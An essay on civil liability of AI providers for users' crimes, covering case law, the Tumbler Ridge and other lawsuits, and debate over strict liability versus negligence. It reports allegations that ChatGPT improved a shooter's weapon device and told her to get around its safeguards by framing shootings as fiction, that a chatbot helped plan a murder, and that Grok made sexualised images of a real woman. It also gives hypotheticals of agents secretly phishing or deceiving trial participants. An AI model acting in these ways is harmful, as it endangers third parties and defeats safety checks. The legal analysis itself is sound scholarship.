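Liability changes what a company pays when its assistant helps a wrongdoer, which gives it a reason to control its model for the benefit of people who aren't its customers. Neither liability nor alignment can replace the other, because the company also needs a way to control the model, and alignment provides one by changing how the model responds to requests.

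Suppose that extra training would cost a provider $100,000 and stop 40 frauds of $10,000 each, preventing $400,000 of harm. The training is worth buying if it causes few wrongful refusals. Without liability, the provider would pay the whole cost and avoid nothing except perhaps some bad publicity. If it had to compensate every victim, it would buy the training, which would save it $400,000 in damages. But if only one victim in ten could discover which assistant wrote the fraudulent letters, the training would save the provider only $40,000, which is less than it costs.

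In that case, a direct requirement to train and test the model may work better than damages. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend using both. Courts could treat releasing an AI henchman as careless in itself, so that the company would owe damages for the injuries the henchman caused. For the most dangerous uses, especially in government, anyone who wanted to use an AI agent would first have to show that it follows the law.

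Each method can also correct a fault in the other. A company that only has to pass a test may train its model only to pass, as Texas bars could with their staff courses. If the company remains liable for harm after the test, it has a reason to care how the model behaves in real use. But a company that faces only liability may have its model refuse every request that mentions an investment. Counting wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers in the test, as Imperial and colleagues did for website copying, would reveal this.

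## Can a provider be sued today for a user's crime?

Crime victims in the United States are already suing AI providers. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a tracker that counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, though many concern harm to the users themselves. The victims mostly rely on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products. The providers respond with defences that courts developed for publishers, websites and gun makers.

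Early in a case, a provider can ask the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes the victim's account of the facts is true and decides only whether the law would allow a claim based on that account. A claim that survives this stage can still fail at trial. The main cases about users' crimes had not passed this stage by early December 2026, so nearly everything that follows about AI is an allegation or a defence.

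### Section 230: who wrote the words?

Suppose the pensioners find out which assistant wrote the swindler's letters and sue its provider. Their first obstacle is Section 230, which protects online services from liability only for information that somebody else provided. But the statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it. Because the assistant composed the letters, its provider has a much weaker claim to protection than a forum where the swindler posted his own offer.

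Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this in 2023, when the Supreme Court heard Gonzalez v. Google. He said that AI that writes poetry or polemics does more than choose or arrange other people's material. The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230. A provider can still argue that the harmful part came from the user. If the swindler wrote the letters himself and asked the assistant to correct the spelling, the false offer would be his. If he typed one line about a bond and the assistant made up the issuer's history, the assistant would have produced much of the deception.

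Section 230 also gives companies less protection when victims sue them for failing to give a warning. In 2016, the federal appeals court that covers California let a woman sue the owner of Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. She said the owner knew that two men were using the site to find women to drug and rape, and failed to warn her. The court held that Section 230 did not block her claim because the company could have warned her without removing or editing anyone's posts.

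Another way around the statute is to attack a service's design instead of its content. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that lawyers did this in a case against Meta and YouTube, arguing that the companies had built addictive features. In March 2026 a California jury held both companies liable for harm to a young woman. Victims of AI-assisted crime could similarly argue that weak safeguards are a design fault. But a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and the young woman had used the services herself.

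### Are a chatbot's answers protected speech?

The First Amendment limits what the government can do about speech. Since the Supreme Court decided New York Times v. Sullivan in 1964, these limits have also applied to damages that courts award in private lawsuits. OpenAI argues that conversations with its chatbot deserve the same protection as books and video games.

Tone, who works for the free-speech group FIRE, explains the case that helps providers most, Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons. Two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia that described a poisonous species as safe. An appeals court refused to make the publisher pay, because the ideas in a book are not a product in the sense that a car is, and because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. Other courts used similar reasoning to reject lawsuits that blamed suicides on the game Dungeons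 & Dragons and on an Ozzy Osbourne song.

Tone adds a practical argument that resembles Hamdani's. Newspaper editors can read each sentence before printing it, but a developer can't read everything its model will say. If developers were liable for any answer that later led to harm, they would stop their models from discussing whole subjects.

This is a good reason to protect general information, but the comparison with books is weaker when a user harms somebody else. The mushroom hunters chose to trust the encyclopedia, while the pensioners never saw the swindler's conversation with the assistant and could not judge it. A book also gives every reader the same text, whereas an assistant can respond to one person's stated plan.

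Courts have sometimes allowed claims over speech that helped a crime. Tone cites claims against a magazine that printed a "gun for hire" advertisement and a publisher that sold a detailed manual for contract killers, though free-speech advocates dispute both decisions. He also accepts that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech integral to a crime. His example is a stranger who hears that you intend to rob a particular bank, coaches you through the robbery and suggests where to hide the money. The assistant's help with the swindler's letters would look much like that coaching if he had told it the bond was invented, and more like a general guide to writing sales letters if he hadn't.

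In May 2025, Florida trial judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss a chatbot lawsuit on free-speech grounds, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which runs an app for talking to AI characters, over her son's suicide. The company relied on the Osbourne and Dungeons & Dragons cases, Courthouse News reported, but Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech at all. Judges elsewhere are free to disagree with her, and the case was about harm to a user rather than a crime committed by one.

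### What does a provider owe to strangers?

To win a negligence claim, the pensioners would have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care. American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it does require them to take reasonable care when their own actions create or increase a danger. So it matters a great deal whether a victim accuses the provider of failing to prevent the crime or of adding to the danger.

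A provider can be accused of helping with the crime, because its assistant gave the user advice, encouragement or material that made it easier, or of knowing what the user was planning and telling nobody. If accused of keeping quiet, the provider can reply that it had no duty to rescue anyone, unless it had a special relationship with the user or the victim, such as a school has with its pupils. That reply isn't enough if the provider is accused of helping, because that accusation is about what its own product did.

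On the first accusation, courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable. Tone argues that the developer of a general assistant has little reason to foresee any particular bombing, unlike the author of a guide to blowing up a named building. This argument is persuasive about the decision to release the assistant, but less so about a conversation in which the user has described his plan, because the developer's computers have processed the plan even if no employee has read it. Courts have not settled whether a company "knows" something that only its computers have processed.

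Judges can also take over-blocking into account. California courts, for example, consider how a new duty would affect the community before recognising it. A judge could accept that the swindler's fraud was foreseeable and still find no duty, because providers would respond by refusing thousands of honest advisers.

Tone compares a chatbot's advice to advice from a stranger. In Yania v. Bigan (1959), a Pennsylvania court found that a man who had taunted another into jumping into a flooded trench was not liable for his drowning. The court reasoned that an adult can decide for himself whether to accept a dare. That reasoning might protect a provider sued by its own user. It would help little if the provider were sued by someone the user attacked, because that person never heard the advice.

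### Who caused the harm?

The pensioners would also have to prove that the provider's carelessness caused their losses. The provider could argue that the swindler caused them by choosing to commit fraud. Courts once accepted the same argument from bars that had served drunk drivers. Most now reject it when the risk of the crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If writing fraudulent letters for a swindler is careless, it is because he may post them, so his posting them would probably not excuse the provider.

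A claimant will find it harder to show that a refusal would have made any difference. They usually have to prove that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided. If a court believed that the swindler could have written the same letters that evening with a downloaded model, it would have to reject the claim. A provider would find this argument harder to make in a case about advanced hacking that required its strongest model.

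### Aiding and abetting: when is knowledge enough?

Victims can also argue that a provider aided and abetted the crime, meaning it knowingly gave substantial help. This claim is attractive to victims because it makes the helper share responsibility for the wrong itself. But three Supreme Court decisions since 2023 have made such claims hard to win.

In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law. The group had used the companies' sites to recruit and raise money. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. They knew terrorists were among their users, but had treated them like everyone else and had no particular connection with the attack. As Tone notes, the Court described the complaint as one about "passive nonfeasance", or failing to act. The Court also explained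 that the less help a defendant gives, the more clearly the claimant has to show that it meant to take part.

Mexico's lawsuit against Smith & Wesson failed for similar reasons in 2025. Mexico tried to overcome gun makers' federal immunity by arguing that they had aided illegal sales to traffickers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that they had assisted. The makers also sold mainly to independent distributors, and their failure to impose stricter controls on dealers did not count as helping them break the law.

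The defendant in Cox v. Sony, which the Court decided on 25 March 2026, knew much more. Over two years, the internet provider Cox Communications received more than 163,000 notices linking particular subscribers' connections to copyright infringement, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook*, and it closed only 32 accounts. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. Cox had a policy against infringement and warned and suspended some subscribers, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, but an appeals court thought it was enough for liability that Cox kept serving people it knew would infringe.

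The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Internet access has substantial lawful uses, so selling it does not prove intent.

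Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, because the facts didn't show that it intended to help infringers. But Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) quotes her objection that the majority's reasoning "needlessly curtails secondary liability". She would have let copyright owners bring ordinary aiding-and-abetting claims as well. Under her approach, a company that knowingly and substantially helped a particular infringer might be liable even if its service had many lawful uses.

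An AI provider would often cite Cox, since an assistant has even more lawful uses than most services. If 163,000 notices about specific connections didn't prove intent, one flag on a user's account could hardly prove it. The decision may also weaken the takedown system for access providers, because a company that faces no liability for ignoring notices has less reason to meet safe-harbour conditions.

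Even so, Cox doesn't settle a negligence claim. Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, points out that the copyright statute contains no rules on contributory infringement, so the courts had to develop their own. Those rules decide when a company is liable for someone else's infringement, whereas negligence concerns the company's own carelessness and doesn't require intent to harm. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone is liable even if he didn't mean to hit anyone. Negligence is also mostly state law, which state courts interpret for themselves.

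Cox also differs from an AI provider in that it carried its subscribers' data without writing any of it. Jones Day expects copyright owners to argue that AI companies are different because they trained their models and made design choices that affect the output. The firm regards the question as open even within copyright law.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The largest group of cases concerns a shooting on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. It did not tell the police, and she opened another account.

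Victims and families filed seven lawsuits in California in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more in September. British Columbia followed with its own lawsuit on 21 September. According to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the province wants compensation for costs such as a replacement school and mental health support. By November, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting.

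The claimants' accusation about what OpenAI knew is unusually detailed. They say that its automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that its safety staff recommended telling the police, and that senior executives overruled them. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that the claimants attribute the decision to Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. OpenAI says it concluded that the conversations did not meet its threshold for contacting the police.

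*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the September lawsuits also accuse the company of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement", which is the language of aiding and abetting. Mother Jones later published accounts of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which are summarised in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The chatbot reportedly praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer, suggested how to improve it, and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction.

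If these accounts are accurate, they strengthen a negligence claim, because the assistant did more than supply facts. They are less useful for proving that OpenAI intended to help with the crime. Closing a user's account suggests that the company wanted her to stop, and courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot's encouragement can count as its maker's intent.

OpenAI first tried to move the cases to Canada. It argued that British Columbia's courts were best placed to judge questions about local policing, mental health care and gun rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The claimants replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. Where the cases are heard may matter a great deal, because British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little compensation.

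On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) describes its two main arguments: that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot, and that neither OpenAI nor Altman had a duty to warn the police. The first argument applies more to the accusation that ChatGPT helped the shooter than to the accusation that OpenAI failed to warn the police. A judge could rule that every answer was protected speech and still have to decide whether OpenAI should have called the police.

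Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has not decided either question. On 3 December she ordered the release of most of the conversations, which OpenAI had tried to keep secret, but withheld those about weapons and explosives. She found that OpenAI had not shown that a federal law on the privacy of electronic messages applied to ChatGPT. She also said a central issue was how the chatbot responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems, so what ChatGPT said may matter as much as what OpenAI's staff knew.

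Causation will be difficult for both sides. The province says a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. But the attack came eight months later, so to accept this a jury would have to believe the police would have done something with lasting effect, such as removing guns from the home. OpenAI can hardly claim that closing the account was enough, since the shooter opened another.

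### Other crimes, other accusations

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a student, who has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, sued OpenAI in May 2026. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports her claim that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She also says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when a conversation suggested that the police needed to investigate.

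OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known is stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI's staff had read the shooter's conversations. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing over the Florida attack responds that the First Amendment can't shield the company's conduct.

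Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends OpenAI on the facts, saying that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that didn't obviously come from somebody planning murder. A student could have learned when the student union was busy by walking past it. If the conversations contained nothing more, it would be hard to show that ChatGPT made the attack more likely. The questions would look more suspicious together, though, especially if the same user had asked about guns and publicity for mass shootings.

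Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a North Carolina lawsuit which alleges that ChatGPT helped to create a user's criminal intention. According to the suit, it fed a woman's delusions about her husband, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her kill him and escape punishment. The case doesn't fit neatly into either misuse or malfunction, because the assistant allegedly did what its user wanted after influencing what she wanted. A provider can't easily blame everything on a user's choice if its own product distorted that choice.

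The writer Ashley St. Clair is suing xAI, alleging that its chatbot, Grok, altered photographs of her at users' request to make them sexually explicit or demeaning. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists her claims, which include defective design, negligence, public nuisance and violation of privacy. She has sued only the company and doesn't identify the users in her complaint.

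St. Clair may have an easier time with causation than the other claimants because Grok allegedly made the harmful image itself, whereas a shooter has to buy a gun and carry out an attack after the conversation ends. xAI also has a harder time arguing that somebody else created the material, although users supplied the photographs and the instructions. A filter can also recognise a request to undress a real person much more reliably than a false offer of a bond, because the request itself reveals the problem.

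### The therapist's duty to protect

One of the Tumbler Ridge claimants, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI should have the same duty as a therapist. He relies on Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes the case. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her.

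The court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist's special relationship with the patient creates this duty to a stranger. California later turned the rule into a statute that lets therapists meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states where therapists have a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit them to disclose a threat, and four that recognise neither rule.

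Stacey says that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor its chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist. That reply deals with the statute well enough, but not fully with Tarasoff, where the court based the therapist's duty on the relationship with a dangerous person and knowledge of the danger. A judge could extend that reasoning to the relationship between a provider and a user. But a therapist examines the patient and is trained to judge what patients mean, while the staff who review chats see only text from someone they have never met.

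Lior proposes a narrow version of the duty, which would arise when an automated system had flagged a conversation as dangerous. The company might meet it by restricting the account or, in extreme cases, by telling the police or an emergency contact. Lior calls the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward, because the software flagged the account and people then reviewed it. Lior would also consider a duty to protect users from themselves, and cites a lawsuit by the father of a man who killed himself after Google's system had flagged his account 38 times in five weeks.

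The proposal has the advantage that a court could judge the company's response to a warning without deciding whether an AI model is a defective product. Lior also thinks the duty would conflict less with confidentiality than therapists' duty does, because the law protects chatbot users' privacy less. This argument is weaker, because users' need for confidential advice doesn't depend on how much privacy the law gives them.

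False alarms are a more serious difficulty, as Lior recognises, and they are why human review matters. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Software flags nine of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. If the company reported every flag, the police would get more than 1,100 false reports for each real one. If trained reviewers first cleared 99% of the false alarms but also wrongly cleared one of the nine attackers, the police would get about 100 false reports and eight real ones. Those reports might be worth having if officers could make careful enquiries, but a visit from armed police can harm an innocent person.

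Tarasoff also involved a named victim. Violent talk often has no obvious target, and some courts require a close connection between the threat and the person harmed. A duty to tell the police would partly avoid this problem, since officers can look into a threat before anyone knows whom it concerns. Such a duty would not help the pensioners much, because Tarasoff is about serious violence and nothing in the swindler's request would have led a reviewer to think he was dangerous.

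If a company's duty depended on what it had flagged, AI companies would have the same reason to look away that Gadinis saw in financial firms, since the strongest evidence against OpenAI is its own internal review. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse when the danger is well known. But a company can choose a less sensitive filter for legitimate reasons, such as privacy, and a court may find it hard to tell whether the company did so for those reasons or to avoid liability.

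### Why did OpenAI change its rules?

In 2025 OpenAI contacted the police only when it saw evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to other people. It loosened this test after the shooting. In a late February 2026 letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, the company said it no longer expected a user to have discussed a target, a method and a time before it reported them. It added that under the new test it would have reported the account it closed in June 2025.

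The order of events suggests that publicity and government pressure mattered more at first than lawsuits. Shortly after the shooting, The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI staff had considered warning the police. The company wrote to the minister within days, and the first victims sued in April. Fear of liability may also have played a part, as it seems to have with the Texas bars, because OpenAI's lawyers must have expected to be in court soon. But OpenAI had to answer the minister immediately, while a lawsuit would take years and might fail.

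OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia says he also promised reforms that the company never made. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

By then governments were going to court themselves, which makes their pressure hard to separate from liability. British Columbia wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it detects and responds to threats of violence. Florida sued the company in June 2026 and also opened a criminal investigation. Kveglis (2026) reports in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* that the state's attorney general asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models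 until it adds safety measures. OpenAI wrote its new reporting test voluntarily and could change it again, but it would need a court's permission to depart from an order.

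## Should liability be strict, or depend on fault?

The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting accuse the company of negligence, so they need evidence of what a careful company would have done. They would not need that evidence under strict liability, which applies even to a company that took care. Two American legal scholars disagree about which rule suits AI developers. Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems, with punitive damages for companies that narrowly avoid a catastrophe. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

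### What counts as reasonable care?

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that, under negligence, breaking a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred is powerful evidence of carelessness, and so is ignoring the industry's usual safety practices. But following those practices doesn't prove that a company was careful. Weil points out in *Liability for AI Harms*, a 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that a whole industry can neglect a cheap precaution. If somebody demonstrated a better fraud filter at a reasonable price, every provider that ignored it might be careless.

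Weil also describes a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it left out a precaution and:

cost of the precaution < harm that the precaution would be expected to prevent

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests a year for investment letters in bulk. Before its assistant writes anything, the provider could phone the adviser named on the account, at a cost of $10 a request, including the adviser's time. The calls would cost $100,000 and might stop 30 frauds of $10,000 each. A provider that didn't make them would be careless, because pensioners would lose $300,000. But if 90% of the swindlers who were refused got the same letters elsewhere, the calls would prevent only $30,000 of harm, and reasonable care would not require them.

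These figures are invented, and courts seldom have real ones. Weil treats the formula as a rough guide to which missing precautions a court is likely to criticise.

### Do courts ask too little?

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, objects to negligence mainly because courts look at a narrow set of precautions. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, asking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have released such a capable model at all.

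A strictly liable company would have to ask that question itself, because it would pay for the harm whatever the answer. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that strict liability would encourage companies to invent new safeguards. Under negligence, a company that already takes reasonable care owes no damages, so inventing a better safeguard would not reduce what it owes.

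Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the decision to release a product as careless. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaks its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

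The Pennsylvania case shows that courts have this power, but a drug that nobody should take is an extreme example. A general assistant helps far more people than it harms, so a court is unlikely to decide that its developer should never have released it. For most lawsuits about such assistants, Weil is probably right that the argument will be about particular safeguards.

### How far do they disagree about misuse?

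Weil is most concerned about AI systems that do harm their users never wanted. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. Under a negligence rule, the victims might have nobody to sue, because the user was careful and the developer may have used every known safeguard. Weil would make the developer pay even if it was not at fault.

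Weil is more cautious when the user intends the harm. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had used commercial services to clone Taylor Swift's voice and make phone calls asking for donations. He argued that the companies behind such services should have something to lose, because victims can rarely sue the scammers. Weil answered that a company should certainly pay if a reasonable precaution would have stopped the scam. He would make liability strict only if the product's risks to outsiders exceeded its benefits to them.

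Labenz thought most such products would pass this test, and an assistant that writes letters almost certainly would. Both scholars would therefore apply negligence to the pensioner letters. They disagree about misuse mainly when a model has unusually dangerous abilities, such as designing a virus or attacking a power grid.

### The coding tutor and the thief

Ramakrishnan's examples of misuse show why strict liability in every case would go too far. In one, an assistant teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. In another, an assistant makes it much easier to send bulk email, and a criminal uses it to spread malware. Under a general rule of strict liability, both developers would owe damages, even though their assistants only taught well and sent email efficiently. Ramakrishnan thinks almost all courts would reject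 this result.

The pensioner letters are a harder case, because the assistant wrote the words that deceived the victims. But an honest adviser would want the same words, so the argument about useful services still applies.

More broadly, Ramakrishnan, like Hamdani, expects a company to refuse too many requests if it must pay for all of the harm but earns only part of the benefit. He gives the example of a user who asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take. A developer that had to pay damages whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves might train its model to say very little, even though most people ask in order to stay safe.

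He also doubts that developers could insure themselves against every misuse. The maker of a self-driving car can anticipate most of the ways people might misuse it, but people can misuse a general assistant in as many ways as they can use it. In 2012 California's Supreme Court refused to hold manufacturers liable for harm caused by other companies' products that customers used with theirs, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against such unpredictable risks.

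This argument is weaker for fraud than for rare disasters. If victims could trace frauds to particular assistants, insurers would soon have thousands of claims to estimate future losses from. A negligence rule also creates uncertainty, because insurers have to guess what a jury will consider reasonable.

### Which abilities are abnormally dangerous?

Weil would confine strict liability to risks that make an activity abnormally dangerous. American courts already apply strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, because these activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people take care. Weil argues that training the most advanced models is clearly uncommon, since it requires enormous computing power. The main question, then, is whether this training creates a large, foreseeable risk that care can't remove.

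Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to become common as more companies learn to build such models, which would weaken the legal argument. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them. They reason, for instance, that guns are dangerous because people misuse them, not because shops sell them. A legislature could change the rule, but it would still have to say which abilities the rule covered.

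Ramakrishnan compares three abilities:

- carrying out a long cyberattack on essential services without human help
- finding weaknesses in sophisticated software
- finding weaknesses in simple software

The first is the most dangerous, but he sees no natural boundary between the three. A judge would have to ask, as judges already do in negligence cases, how much harm each was likely to do and whether the developer had a good enough reason to release it.

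He adds that releasing a tool for finding software flaws may prevent more attacks than it causes, because defenders can use it too. A strictly liable developer would pay for the attacks the tool caused but get no credit for those it prevented.

These are good reasons against strict liability for hacking tools in general. They are weaker for biology, where Ramakrishnan himself describes the ability to design or make new pathogens without human help as abnormally dangerous. A legislature could impose strict liability for that specific ability and apply negligence to the rest.

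### Could subsidies protect the benefits?

Supporters of strict liability propose to address the problem of lost benefits by paying for the benefits separately. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for beneficial kinds of AI. The economist Steven Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, argues that strict liability combined with subsidies is better in principle than negligence.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how an assistant responds to a particular request. Suppose a user asks for code that could either test a company's security or break into its computers. The provider would earn 20 cents by supplying the code but expects that it would owe 50 cents in damages, so it refuses. A grant of $100 million a year makes no difference, because the provider keeps the money whether or not its assistant answers. It would supply the code only if somebody paid it more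 than 30 cents to do so.

The government would have to know what each request was worth to other people, as it would with Lichtman and Posner's subsidy for internet service providers. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature will create such a detailed scheme, or that officials could run it well. He argues that until it exists, judges shouldn't choose a liability rule that depends on it.

Weil points out that sparing companies from damages is a badly targeted subsidy, since it rewards risky products as well as safe ones. He also expects liability to encourage companies to find safeguards that preserve most of the benefits. That is a good answer where such safeguards exist, but it is less persuasive for requests like the one for security code, because the same code helps both attackers and defenders. In the interview, Weil accepted that the benefits can be hard to separate from the risks of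 misuse, which is why he wouldn't apply strict liability to all misuse.

Even under a negligence rule, a careful provider may lose a case by mistake or pay to settle one, so it still has some reason to refuse useful requests. Ramakrishnan suggests judges could dismiss more negligence claims early. That would protect useful answers, but some victims with good claims would lose before seeing the provider's internal records.

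### When the harm is more than a company can pay

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so if a disaster would bankrupt it several times over, making the disaster somewhat smaller wouldn't reduce what it pays. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives such a company a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because under negligence a careful company may owe nothing.

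Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. With no precautions, the chance of disaster is 2%. A safety regime costing $10 million reduces it to 1%, one costing $50 million to 0.5%, and one costing $200 million to 0.1%. He assumes that the developer has assets of $5 billion but doesn't calculate which regime it would choose. The following calculation, which is not his, uses his costs and risks but assumes assets of $35 billion. It counts the developer's cost as the price of the regime plus the expected loss of its assets.

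| Spending on safety | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost if reasonable care means the $200 million regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $700 million | $700 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $360 million | $360 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $225 million | $225 million |
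| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $235 million | $200 million |

Society does best with the $200 million regime. A strictly liable developer would choose the $50 million regime, because that would cost it $225 million in total, while the $200 million regime would cost it $235 million. Under negligence, a developer would choose the $200 million regime, because it would then owe nothing if disaster struck and would pay only the $200 million.

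This advantage exists only if the developer's assets are between $30 billion and $37.5 billion. A developer with less than $30 billion would find the $50 million regime cheaper, even though a court would call that choice careless. A developer with more than $37.5 billion has enough to lose that it would choose the $200 million regime under strict liability alone.

Ramakrishnan's own developer, with assets of $5 billion, is far below this range. Its expected loss if it took no precautions would be only $100 million, so no liability rule could make it spend $200 million on safety. If courts required only the $50 million regime, the developer would choose that regime under negligence, but the $10 million one under strict liability. With this lower standard, negligence works better than strict liability for developers with assets between $4 billion and $8 billion. But a developer worth more than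 $37.5 billion would also stop at the $50 million regime under negligence, whereas strict liability would lead it to choose the $200 million one.

Negligence therefore works better than strict liability for some companies that can't pay for a disaster and worse for some richer ones, depending on the standard courts set. The calculation also assumes that courts always judge care correctly. Negligence would have a smaller advantage if a developer thought a jury might find it negligent despite the $200 million regime.

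Ramakrishnan doesn't think negligence solves the problem either. He concludes that no form of liability gives companies enough reason to prevent harm that would bankrupt them. Liability could even make matters worse after a disaster, because a company that expects to lose everything in court might release another risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Punitive damages for near misses

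Weil's solution is to charge companies for catastrophes that almost happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The evidence also shows that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would let each victim collect $20 million in punitive damages, so that the company pays for that risk while it still has money.

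But $2 billion would be enough only if the company had been certain to face such a lawsuit. If the chance of a near miss had been 10%, the company would have expected to pay just $200 million, so the punitive damages would have to be $20 billion to make it take the full risk into account.

Weil said in the interview that if the most a company could pay was $1 trillion and the possible catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, near misses would have to be ten times as likely as the catastrophe. Nobody knows whether they are. Weil also accepts that companies might learn to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe, so he would award these damages only to the extent that the same precautions reduce both risks.

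Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the compensation. In Weil's example the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Weil replies that a regulator has to make similar estimates with less information, before anything has gone wrong.

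In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests putting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. He would also apply the idea to misuse, such as when someone uses a model to make a virus that infects a few people but fails to spread. The pensioners would get no punitive damages of this kind, because their swindler could not have caused a catastrophe.

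### What insurance could add

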